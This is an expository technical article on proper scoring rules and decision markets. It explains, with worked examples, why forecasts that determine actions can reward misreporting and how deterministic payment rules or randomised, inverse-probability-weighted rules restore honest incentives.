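# Decision markets and scoring rules for predictions that influence their own outcomes

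## Scoring rules, prediction markets and forecasts that guide decisions

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, for example, the rule calculates a score from that forecast and whether it rained. The score may serve as a mark or determine a tournament ranking or a payment. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if a forecaster cannot raise her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces proper rules from meteorology in the 1950s into economics and psychology. Two large public forecasting sites now use them, Good Judgment Open with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

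The property depends on the forecast not affecting the event. A rain forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a firm that asks how two advertising campaigns would sell plans to run the one with the better forecast. The same problem arises in a *decision market*, where traders bet on the consequences of each possible choice and the prices then determine the choice. It also arises for researchers who want to reward an AI system only for accurate answers, since somebody will read the answers and act on them.

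### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The theory has two parties. The *principal* asks the question and pays. The *expert*, who may be a person or a machine, forecasts. Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and let the expert report a probability p for it. The two best-known scores are

- Brier score: S(p, y) = −(p − y)²
- logarithmic score: S(p, 1) = ln p and S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p)

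Brier published the quadratic score in 1950, and Good published the logarithmic score in 1952. Both reach their maximum of zero when the expert was certain and right. An expert who was certain and wrong gets −1 under the Brier score but minus infinity under the logarithmic score. Higher scores are better here, though Waghmare and Ziegel warn that most of the recent statistical literature flips the sign and treats a score as a penalty. Some authors also sum the squared errors over both outcomes, which only doubles the Brier score.

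Suppose an expert believes that rain has probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7 she scores −0.09 when it rains and −0.49 when it does not, so she expects 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If she exaggerates to 0.9, the two scores become −0.01 and −0.81, and she expects −0.25. If she hedges at 0.5 she gets −0.25 for certain. Nothing beats 0.7, and a little algebra shows why. For an expert who believes q and reports p, the expected Brier score comes to

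−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Her report has no bearing on the first term. The second is a fine for misreporting, and it vanishes only at p = q.

Many reasonable-looking formulas give the expert a reason to misreport her belief. Suppose she reports a probability p of rain and receives p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is largest at p = 1, so she will claim certainty. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of report p when the expert believes q. A rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when p = q. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

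### What an honest expert expects to earn

The first term in the Brier formula, −q(1 − q), is what an expert with belief q expects to earn by telling the truth. Call this quantity G(q). It turns out that G contains the whole rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a standard journal article in 2007, proved that (leaving aside some irregular cases) a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, that is, when the curve bends upwards everywhere and has no straight stretch. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 had given versions for finitely many outcomes. For a yes-or-no event the recipe is

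S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p),

where G′ is the slope of G. Put in G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the Brier score comes out. Put in G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and the result is the logarithmic score.

The theorem can be seen by plotting G as a curve over beliefs from 0 to 1. When the expert reports p, she picks the tangent to the curve at p, and her expected score is the height of that line at her true belief q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so her expected score is at most G(q), which she gets by reporting q. Conversely, under any proper rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line in q. The best achievable score at each q is the maximum of these lines, which is always a convex function of q.

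Under the Brier score, an honest expert's expected score is lowest for an even-odds event, at −0.25. It rises to −0.09 for an event with probability 0.9 and to 0 for a sure thing, so she scores higher on more predictable events without being any more skilled. For forecasters this is mostly a nuisance. Gneiting and Raftery caution that average scores from different places or seasons mix skill with how predictable the weather was. Meteorologists correct for this with "skill scores", which measure the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Skill scores are generally not proper, though the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

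No strictly proper rule has a flat G, because G must be strictly convex, so every such rule pays the expert more in expectation at some probabilities than at others. The principal can still tilt G by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel count scoring rules that differ only by such a payment as equivalent, because it gives the expert no reason to change the report. For example, adding a dollar to the Brier score whenever it rains changes G(p) to p², so the expert now expects the most when rain is certain and the least when drought is certain.

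That is harmless if the expert has no control over which event she faces, but not if she can choose it. If a report of 0.5 left an event at even odds while a report of 0.7 pushed its probability to 0.9, the accurate report would score −0.25 on average and the inaccurate one −0.09 − 0.04 = −0.13. The inaccurate report scores higher because it makes the event more predictable, and most failures in the theory of influential forecasts arise in a similar way.

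### From one expert to a market

A scoring rule handles one expert at a time, so a principal who consults ten experts gets ten forecasts. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls the literature on merging them mostly discouraging. A *prediction market* merges opinions through trade. People buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.30 reads as a forecast of 30%. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the results of US presidential elections than concurrent opinion polls did in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8. But markets need many traders. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they are uninformed, nobody will bet against that person, and the information never reaches the price.

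Hanson's *market scoring rule* covers both cases. The principal posts a starting forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time, and after the event each person who did so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced:

payment = s(new forecast) − s(old forecast).

The payment can be negative, so traders must put down a deposit. Since a trader cannot alter the old forecast, she maximises the difference by maximising s(new forecast), and a proper rule makes her own belief the best choice for that. (This is the case of a trader who reports once. Traders who expect to come back have a more complicated problem.)

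Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, Ana moves it to 0.7, Ben moves it to 0.9, and the event happens. With a logarithmic score in units of $100, Ana gets 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5) = $33.65 and Ben gets 100 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.7) = $25.13. Ana's 0.7 cancels in the sum, so the principal pays $58.78, the same amount a single expert would have earned for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. The principal cannot lose more than 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, however many people trade.

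Ana can do this without seeing any scores, by buying $1 contracts from an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and raises its price as she buys. If it has sold n contracts on the event and none against it, the logarithmic rule sets the price at eⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰ / (eⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰ + 1). To push the price from 0.5 to 0.7, Ana buys about 84.73 contracts for $51.08. If the event happens, she collects $84.73 and is $33.65 ahead, as before. If it doesn't, she loses her $51.08, which also matches the scoring rule, since 100 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.5) = −51.08. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) cites a proof by Chen and Vaughan that every strictly proper scoring rule has a corresponding market maker of this kind, so results about scoring rules also hold for contract markets.

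### Decision markets and futarchy

Most people who want a forecast want it to help them make a decision. In *Decision Markets*, a talk on what he called the policy-advice industry, Hanson (1999) proposed that speculators, who lose money when they are wrong, estimate the results of policies, such as the crime rate if a government adopts gun control. He complained that the public was getting poor estimates from the pundits, academics and advocates who already supplied them.

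Traders can price the same outcome under each choice. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses the example of a commander deciding whether to move troops, which could affect the risk of war. One contract pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the first costs $0.30 and the second $0.06, traders put the chance of war if the troops move at 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%. A matching pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the commander compares the two. Each of these probabilities is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of the outcome for one action. Hanson's other examples include a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive and unemployment if the central bank raises interest rates.

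Markets of this kind already existed in 1996, when the Iowa Electronic Markets priced each party's share of the presidential vote conditional on who won the Republican nomination. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, later used those prices to show how a party might consult a market about its candidate. A party could ignore such a market, but Hanson also sketched a form of government, which he named *futarchy*, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and the state adopts the policies that speculators expect to raise it.

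Wang and Pfeiffer describe a decision market in the strict sense as a set of conditional markets plus a *decision rule*, announced beforehand, that turns their prices into an action. The simplest rule takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. Hanson's list of problems with conditional markets included incentives to bias the price and what he called decision selection bias. For example, troops tend to move when generals already expect trouble, so a high price for war given a troop movement need not mean that the movement causes war. Another problem is that only one action is taken, so nobody can ever check the forecasts for the others.

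### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof that an expert does best by reporting honestly relies on the assumptions that she maximises her expected score, is risk-neutral, has no stake in the outcome, and cannot affect it.

The expert's attitude to risk is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose the principal pays 1 − (p − y)² dollars, and the expert's satisfaction grows with the square root of her money. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Hanson points to an old remedy, paying in lottery tickets. If 1 − (p − y)² is her chance of winning a fixed prize, only her overall chance of winning matters to her, so her attitude to risk no longer affects her report.

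A stake in the outcome need not distort a forecast. A risk-neutral farmer who gains $1,000 if it rains still does best to forecast rain honestly, because her report does not affect whether she receives the money. Her incentive changes if a dollar is worth more to her in one state than in the other. If money is twice as useful to her when it rains, she will report a 0.67 probability of rain when she believes it is 0.5. Her incentive also changes if her report can influence the outcome or the principal's action, because it can then help her get the $1,000. Work on paying experts for advice and results addresses this last case.

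Experts, whether people or machines, may not try to maximise their scores. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, developers train large language models on a loss that is the negative of the logarithmic score, but a trained model does not necessarily plan its answers to raise its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove their main theorems for an expert that does maximise its score, then weaken this assumption to study predictors that learn repeatedly from the outcomes their own forecasts produced. These predictors end up making accurate or nearly accurate forecasts, which a maximiser generally does not.

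Most of the later literature drops the last assumption, which McCarthy stated in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote him as assuming that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event". The mention of the principal matters because McCarthy's principal does act on the forecast. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman for his probabilities, chooses an action, and earns an amount that depends on the action and the weather. A forecast can guide such a decision without weakening the weatherman's incentive to be honest, because whether the client takes an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

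A forecast can influence its own outcome in two ways. In the first, which is how decision markets work, a decision maker uses the forecast to choose an action from a list, and the action affects the outcome. Othman and Sandholm (2010) and Chen and colleagues (2011, 2014) studied scoring rules for this case. The forecast does not change the probability of the outcome given each action, so a correct conditional forecast always exists. The difficulty is paying the expert for accuracy, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, and the expert's own report determines which action that is.

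In the second kind of problem, the forecast can affect the outcome through any channel, for example because readers panic, voters stay at home or a rival changes its plans. Economists and computer scientists call such a forecast *performative*. A correct forecast may not exist. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of many cases therefore leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many. Asking for conditional forecasts turns this into a problem of the first kind, since "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the epidemic only through distancing. If people also choose to stay indoors after reading the news, a conditional forecast can still affect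 the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues represent all these channels with a single function f, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome once the expert has announced p.

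## Why honest forecasts fail when they pick the action

Othman and Sandholm, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), studied a single expert's incentives when the principal can check only the forecast for the action taken. In their model every action ends in success or failure. The expert reports a chance of success for each action, and the principal takes the one with the highest forecast, a decision rule called the *max rule*. The expert then receives a score for her forecast of that action. She knows the decision rule in advance and cares only about her score.

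### The lie that nobody checks

Suppose a firm must choose between two advertising campaigns. An expert believes that campaign A would reach the sales target with probability 0.5 and campaign B with probability 0.25. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from Othman and Sandholm and used the Brier score as the expert's payment. If she reports both probabilities honestly, the firm runs A, and she scores −0.25 whether or not the campaign succeeds.

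Now let her report 0.2 for A and keep the honest 0.25 for B. The firm runs B. She scores −(0.25 − 1)² = −0.5625 if it succeeds and −0.0625 if it fails, so she expects

0.25 × (−0.5625) + 0.75 × (−0.0625) = −0.1875,

or about −0.19. The lie has raised her expected score and halved the firm's chance of reaching its target.

The only false number in her report is the 0.2 for A, and the firm never runs A. If the firm faced a hundred such choices and she lied every time, about 25 campaigns would succeed, as she had forecast, so an auditor who compared her forecasts with the results would find nothing wrong.

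Under the Brier score, an expert who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². In ordinary forecasting she can't affect the first term. Here she can choose between A's −0.25 and B's −0.1875, and she loses no points for understating A's chances because A is then never run. She could also get B chosen by overstating its chances, but that forecast would be scored. If she reported 0.6 for B, the second term would lower her score by 0.1225, to an expected −0.31. She would prefer a campaign that was almost sure to flop to either of these, since at a success rate of 1% she would expect to lose less than 0.01.

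### Why the expert prefers predictable actions

This problem is not specific to the Brier score. If an expert honestly reports the chance of success q of the action the principal takes, her expected score is G(q). She therefore wants the principal to take the action with the highest G(q), and she can nearly always bring this about by understating the other actions' chances of success. Under the max rule, the principal wants the action with the highest q. They want the same action for all possible beliefs only if G increases with q.

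The best-known rules, by contrast, are symmetric, which means that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes nothing, so G(q) = G(1 − q). Because G also bends upwards everywhere, its lowest point is at 0.5. Winkler (1994) observed in *Evaluating Probabilities* that the rules used in practice invariably had this property. With two actions, the expert prefers the worse one exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than one. An expert advising a firm on two campaigns that usually work therefore has no reason to tell this lie, but one advising a drug company on compounds that mostly fail would always recommend the worst.

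Winkler wanted scores that measured skill better, so he introduced a family of asymmetric rules for which G is lowest at a baseline other than one-half, such as the usual frequency of the event. Othman and Sandholm rejected these for the max rule as well. If the baseline is 0.3, G still falls as the probability rises from 0 to 0.3, so an expert who gives two actions chances of 0.2 and 0.1 wants the principal to take the second.

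### Paying more for success

The principal needs a G that is lowest at 0 and climbs all the way to 1. She can get one by adding a bonus to the Brier score whenever the action succeeds. A bonus of k moves the low point of G from 0.5 to (1 − k)/2. With k = 0.5 the expert still misleads the principal about two actions whose chances add up to less than 0.5. With k = 1 the low point reaches 0 and the problem disappears. The payments are then

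S(p, success) = 2p − p² and S(p, failure) = −p²,

with G(p) = p², and this is the rule that Othman and Sandholm constructed. The bonus makes no difference to honesty in ordinary forecasting, but it matters here because the forecast decides which event the expert will be scored on.

The proof that the rule works is short. If a report leads the principal to an action with true chance q and forecast p, the expert expects q² − (p − q)². The most she can hope for is that the principal takes the action with the highest q and that her forecast for it is correct. An honest report achieves both. For the two campaigns, whose true chances are 0.5 and 0.25, the expected scores are:

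| Report for A | Report for B | Campaign run | Brier score | Brier score plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Othman and Sandholm also gave conditions under which a differentiable rule works, which Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, restate with a correction. Let f(p) be the payment for success and g(p) the payment for failure when the expert has reported p for the action taken. The conditions are:

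- p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, so an expert who believes p gains nothing from a slight change to an honest report;
- p f″(p) + (1 − p) g″(p) < 0, so an honest report is a peak and not a trough;
- p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), which is G(p), strictly increases with p.

Othman and Sandholm left out the second condition, though their proof relies on it. The first two conditions describe an ordinary strictly proper rule, so the third is the only new requirement. The slope of G at p is f(p) − g(p), so the third condition means that, for any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the expert must earn more if the action succeeds than if it fails.

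The logarithmic score cannot meet this condition with any fixed bonus, because the penalty for a success grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Adding 5 for each success moves the minimum of G down to a forecast of about 0.7%, but below that the expert still prefers the action less likely to succeed.

All of this concerns a single expert. In a market the bonus no longer guarantees honesty.

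### Grades of honesty

In the last row of the table, the expert lies about B, reporting 0.1 when she believes 0.25. The firm runs A, as it would have done anyway, and her expected score is the same as for an honest report.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken after the forecast, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about all the others. In their example, a forecaster finds the traffic on Route A hard to predict, so she announces a terrible jam there. The drivers switch to Route B, and she scores well for forecasting Route B accurately. Her forecast is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. The same is true of the forecast by the expert who steers the firm to campaign B.

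Chen and Kash classify each scoring rule in combination with a particular decision rule. *Proper* and *strictly proper* keep their usual meanings, with the whole set of conditional forecasts as the report. Between these is *quasi-strictly proper*, which describes a rule that is proper and under which the expert lowers her expected score by misstating her forecast for any action that her report gives the principal some probability of taking.

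Properness alone guarantees little, since a rule that always pays nothing is proper. The Brier score is not even proper for the max rule, because the expert gains by lying about A. Othman and Sandholm's rule is quasi-strictly proper, but Chen and Kash point out that Othman and Sandholm's own definition of that property mishandled ties. Suppose both actions have a 0.5 chance of success, and the expert reports 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The principal takes the second, which is just as good, and the expert loses nothing. Under the original definition, this understatement disqualified Othman and Sandholm's rule. Chen and Kash's definition allows it, because the expert was truthful about the action the principal took.

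Under the max rule, a principal with a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule takes the best action and learns its true chance of success. She also learns that no other action has a higher chance, but not how much lower the others' chances are or how they rank among themselves. If the firm's preferred campaign fell through, the expert's forecasts for the remaining ones would not help it choose a replacement.

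### What is impossible

Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one that always turns the same forecasts into the same action, has a strictly proper scoring rule. The two campaigns show why under the max rule. Suppose two experts both believe that A's chance is 0.5, but one believes that B's chance is 0.25 and the other believes it is 0.1. The firm runs A whichever of these two forecasts is reported, and the experts agree about A, so both expect the same payment from any given report. Strict properness would require the first expert to expect strictly more from reporting 0.25 for B and the second to expect strictly more from reporting 0.1, which is impossible if their expected payments are the same.

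The argument holds for any payment formula, even one that depends on the forecast for the campaign that the firm did not run. Boeken and colleagues generalise another of Othman and Sandholm's theorems. They show that when the principal takes the action that looks best to her, payments under a proper rule can depend on the forecasts for the other actions only through their effect on which action she takes.

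Chen and Kash extended the impossibility result to some decision rules that involve chance. It holds whenever two different forecasts lead to the same probabilities of taking each action and differ only about actions that cannot be taken. If every action always has some chance of being taken, a strictly proper rule exists, though this remedy has drawbacks. Chen and Kash left open the decision rules between these two cases. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) nearly closed the gap for a single expert. It showed that a decision rule and scoring rule that are strictly proper together can give an action zero probability only for a "nowhere dense" set of forecasts, meaning one that does not fill any region of the space of possible forecasts, however small.

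### Other decision rules and more than two outcomes

Chen and Kash's main theorem describes every proper scoring rule for every decision rule. It extends the result of Gneiting and Raftery, in which each proper rule comes from a convex function G, to a whole table of forecasts. Let P be that table, with an entry P(i, o) for the chance of outcome o under action i. For a deterministic decision rule, a scoring rule is proper exactly when the payment after action i and outcome o has the form

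S(P, i, o) = G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′(i, o).

Here G is a convex function of the table, G′(P) is the table of its slopes at P, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. As before, G(P) is what an honest expert expects to earn. The one new condition is that the slopes must be zero for every action the principal does not take.

For the max rule with two actions, Othman and Sandholm's G is the larger of p_A² and p_B². Its graph is a surface over a square, with the forecast for A along one side and the forecast for B along the other. Where A has the higher forecast, the surface rises with p_A and is level in the direction of p_B. These level stretches rule out strict properness, which requires a strictly convex surface.

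The theorem also shows how to construct quasi-strictly proper combinations of a decision rule and a payment. For any strictly convex function h of the forecasts for one action, the principal chooses the action with the highest h and pays the expert by the ordinary scoring rule that h generates. Setting h = p² gives the max rule and Othman and Sandholm's payment. With h = (1 − p)², the principal takes the action most likely to fail. Chen and Kash also mention a "strange" decision rule, with h = (p − 0.5)², that takes the action whose probability is farthest from 0.5.

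This last case explains what went wrong with the two campaigns. The Brier score has G(p) = −p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)² − 0.25, which is the payment that suits this decision rule, apart from a constant. The Brier score is therefore a good way to pay an expert if the principal wants the most predictable action, and the expert who steered the firm to B gave advice that would have been good for such a principal.

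The example also shows that a workable deterministic rule can switch between actions whose forecast probabilities differ, since the strange rule switches between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. The expert's expected score must be the same for both actions at the switch. This corrects a condition that Chen and Kash attribute to Othman and Sandholm, that such a rule may switch only where the forecast probabilities are equal.

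Many decisions have more than two outcomes. In Chen and Kash's example, a broadcaster chooses a show that might draw fewer than a million viewers, between one and ten million, or more than ten million. Suppose the broadcaster values these outcomes at 0, 1 and 3, and airs the show with the highest expected value U. Chen and Kash propose paying the expert 2U·u − U², where u is the value of the outcome that occurs. If she gives the chosen show's outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then U = 1.4, and she receives −1.96, 0.84 or 6.44.

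This payment is not quasi-strictly proper with three outcomes, although Chen and Kash call it that. The forecast 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 also has U = 1.4 and earns the same payments, so the expert loses nothing by telling the broadcaster that a flop is more than twice as likely as she believes. Chen and Kash's recipe requires h to be strictly convex, but U² is constant across forecasts with the same expected value. A different payment would not help, because the broadcaster switches shows wherever two expected values are equal. The expert's expected scores must be equal there too, so her honest score can depend only on U. The broadcaster still gets the best show and an honest estimate of its value, but not an honest forecast of its audience.

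### The same theorem from convex analysis

Chen and Kash had to prove their theorem from scratch, because a table of conditional forecasts is neither a single probability distribution, which the theory of scoring rules covers, nor a description of what somebody wants, which the theory of auctions covers. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, found one theorem that contains all three. In their model a person has some private information t and reports t′, and her expected payment must be a straight-line function of t once the report is fixed. Honesty is then optimal exactly when the payment has the form

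A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t − t′),

where G is convex and d is its slope at t′. This is the tangent-line picture of a proper scoring rule again, with t in place of a probability. For a fixed report, the expected score in a decision problem is a sum of the true conditional probabilities with fixed weights. It is therefore a straight-line function of them, and Chen and Kash's theorem follows in a few lines.

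The general version also covers a principal who knows that the expert cannot hold certain beliefs. Frongillo and Kash show that excluding beliefs adds essentially no new proper scoring rules. For example, a principal who knows that the expert thinks in whole percentages has the same proper rules to choose from as one who doesn't.

Excluding some beliefs can nevertheless make an existing rule stricter. The impossibility proof relies on two experts who agree about the action taken and disagree about another. Suppose a mechanic must choose between two repairs, knows that exactly one of them will work, and accepts only forecasts in which the two chances add up to one. Two such experts cannot exist, because anyone who gives the first repair a 0.7 chance of working must give the second 0.3. An honest report is then the only best one under Othman and Sandholm's payment rule, and the mechanic learns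 the true chance that the repair she doesn't make would have worked.

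## Randomised decisions that restore honesty

The expert could mislead the firm about campaign A because a firm that turns A down never finds out how A would have done. If the firm sometimes runs the campaign it likes less, it can check either forecast. Chen and Kash found that a strictly proper scoring rule exists for one expert when the decision rule has *full support*, meaning that it gives every action some chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues then found a simple payment that works for any such decision rule, with either a single expert or a market of traders.

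### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

The principal picks an ordinary strictly proper rule, scores the forecast for the action she took, and divides the score by the probability with which she took it. Suppose the firm runs campaign A with chance d_A and campaign B with chance d_B. Let S(p, q) again be the expected score for reporting p when the expert believes q. Before the firm draws lots, she expects

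d_A × S(p_A, q_A) / d_A + d_B × S(p_B, q_B) / d_B = S(p_A, q_A) + S(p_B, q_B).

The chances cancel, so she expects as much as if the firm ran both campaigns and scored both forecasts. Her report still affects which campaign the firm is likely to run, but this no longer affects her expected pay. Under the Brier score, that pay is

−q_A(1 − q_A) − q_B(1 − q_B) − (p_A − q_A)² − (p_B − q_B)².

Under the max rule she could choose which of the first two terms she faced. Now she faces both, and all she can do is avoid the two fines for misreporting. Chen and colleagues call a payment that takes account of the action's chance a *decision scoring rule*. (Oesterheld and Conitzer later used the same name for a payment on a recommended action.)

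Suppose the firm has a 0.9 probability of running the campaign with the higher forecast and a 0.1 probability of running the other. The true chances of success are still 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The table compares the expert's expected pay with and without the division.

| Report for A | Report for B | Campaign with the 0.9 chance | Brier score | Brier score divided by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
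| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.244 | −0.4375 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.203 | −0.5275 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.304 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | −0.246 | −0.46 |

Drawing lots is not enough by itself. In the fourth column, an expert who receives the plain Brier score still gains by reporting 0.2 for A. With the division, the same lie lowers her expected score by 0.09. An honest expert expects −0.4375 under either ordering, so she would not mind if the firm gave B the 0.9. The lie in the last row, which did not lower her expected score under Othman and Sandholm's rule, now lowers it by 0.0225, so the firm learns the true chance of both campaigns.

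Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If she is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and she divides the mark by the chance of picking that question, the expected grade is the same as if she had marked the whole paper.

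Statisticians know this correction as *inverse probability weighting*. If a survey reaches nine in ten city households but only one in ten farms, each farm that answers has to count about nine times as much as each city household for the average to be right. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Markets*, Ruberry (2013) suggests thinking of the whole problem in this way, as a prediction market whose organiser observes the future imperfectly. Unusually, the organiser also chooses what to observe and cares about the result for its own sake.

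### Why every action needs a chance

The impossibility proof for deterministic rules uses two experts who disagree only about a campaign that the firm won't run. The same proof applies to any market in which some final forecast leaves an action with no chance of being chosen, so full support is necessary as well as sufficient for markets.

With a single expert there are exceptions, because her own report sets the chances of each option being chosen. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the firm runs each campaign with a probability proportional to its forecast, so forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B give A a two-thirds chance. If T is the sum of the forecasts and C the sum of their squares, the expert receives 2T − C for a success and −C for a failure, which here are 1.1875 and −0.3125. An honest expert expects to receive p_A² + p_B², and misstating either forecast lowers this by the square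 of the error.

This payment is strictly proper, although the firm never runs a campaign that the expert has called hopeless. It also involves no large multiplier, because a campaign has a small chance of being chosen only when its forecast is small. However, the firm makes a worse decision, and its overall chance of success drops from 0.5 to about 0.417. Chen and colleagues doubted that such exceptions would have a practical use, because they can arise only for a nowhere dense set of forecasts.

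*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the result as follows: incentive compatibility returns exactly when the decision maker commits to choosing every action with positive probability and weights the scores by inverse probability. This is accurate for markets but slightly too strong for a single expert. A principal who only wants one expert to identify the best action needs no randomisation, because Othman and Sandholm's payment already gives the expert an incentive to do so.

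### From one expert to many traders

A market scoring rule pays a trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the old one. In a decision market, her forecast can change the firm's choice, so she may be able to change both scores.

Chen and Kash showed that a payment can be strictly proper for one expert and still fail for this reason. Suppose a market uses their proportional rule and the payments above, and the current forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If a trader who agrees with both numbers moves them to 0.75, the firm becomes less likely to run the better campaign, and the expected score of the old forecast falls by 0.01. The expected score of her new forecast is only 0.005 below the old one's original level, so she expects to make 0.005 by replacing a correct forecast with a wrong one. The next trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change it back, and the firm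 can no longer tell which campaign is better.

Chen and Kash left open whether any randomised rule could avoid this. The 2011 paper's solution was to divide both the old and new scores by the action's probability when the market closes. The expected value of each score, and of the difference between them, then does not depend on the decision.

The paper's example is a manager who must hire one of two developers and wants the one more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%, while a trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires the favourite, an honest trader earns nothing, because she improves only the forecast for A, who is not hired. If she instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, A is hired and she expects a Brier gain of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. With the division, she expects the same 0.01 from honest reporting, whoever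 the manager is likely to hire, and pushing B down to 65% would lower her expected score by 0.0225.

A trader doesn't need to know each option's final chance of being chosen when she trades, as long as she believes that none of these chances will be zero. The manager can even wait for the final forecasts before setting them. As in an ordinary market scoring rule, the guarantee covers only the pay for a single report, so a trader might still mislead others in order to profit from correcting them later.

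### What randomising costs

A firm that always ran campaign A would succeed with probability 0.5. If it runs B a tenth of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. If a successful campaign is worth $1 million, that reduction of 0.025 loses the firm $25,000 on average. The expected loss is larger when the draw selects B, because the firm must then run the campaign it now knows to be worse. Ruberry calls decision markets "useful, if imperfect" because they raise the chance of a good choice but cannot guarantee one.

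The firm can reduce its expected loss by drawing B, the worse campaign, less often. If it draws B one time in a hundred, it gives up only 0.0025 on average, but it must multiply the score for B by a hundred instead of ten. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the results as highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the principal.

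The loss is easy to bound if every action has a minimum chance of being chosen. Suppose the firm runs a logarithmic market like Ana and Ben's for each campaign, with a maximum loss of $69.31. If neither campaign's chance ever falls below 0.1, the firm can lose up to $693. If the minimum is 0.01, it can lose up to $6,931. If the decision rule lets some action's chance come arbitrarily close to zero, the loss has no limit.

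The average payment doesn't change, however, because the chance of choosing an action cancels the division by that chance. A risk-neutral principal should therefore favour the best action as heavily as her budget allows, and Chen and colleagues give a rule for this called *approx-max*. For each action, she takes the most she might owe the traders before dividing by the action's chance, and divides it by her budget to get the smallest chance she can give that action. The best action also gets any remaining probability.

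Suppose both campaign markets open at 0.5 and traders move only B's price, to 0.25. Before dividing by the chance of running B, the most the firm could owe is 100 × (ln 0.75 − ln 0.5) = $40.55, if it runs B and B fails. With a budget of $1,000, it can set that chance as low as about 4%. A's price has not moved, so the chance of running A only has to be above zero. With many actions and a small budget, the minimum chances can add up to more than one, and then no decision rule keeps the firm within its budget.

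The traders carry risk too, and the guarantee of honesty assumes that they are indifferent to it. In the campaign example with the Brier score, an honest expert gets −0.28 if the firm runs A, −0.63 if it runs B and B fails, and −5.63 if it runs B and B succeeds. A risk-averse expert would be tempted to move her forecast for B towards 0.5 to reduce that last loss. Paying in lottery tickets would still remove this temptation, but a ticket cannot have more than a 100% chance of winning, so the principal would have to shrink the ordinary scores tenfold to make room for the multiplier.

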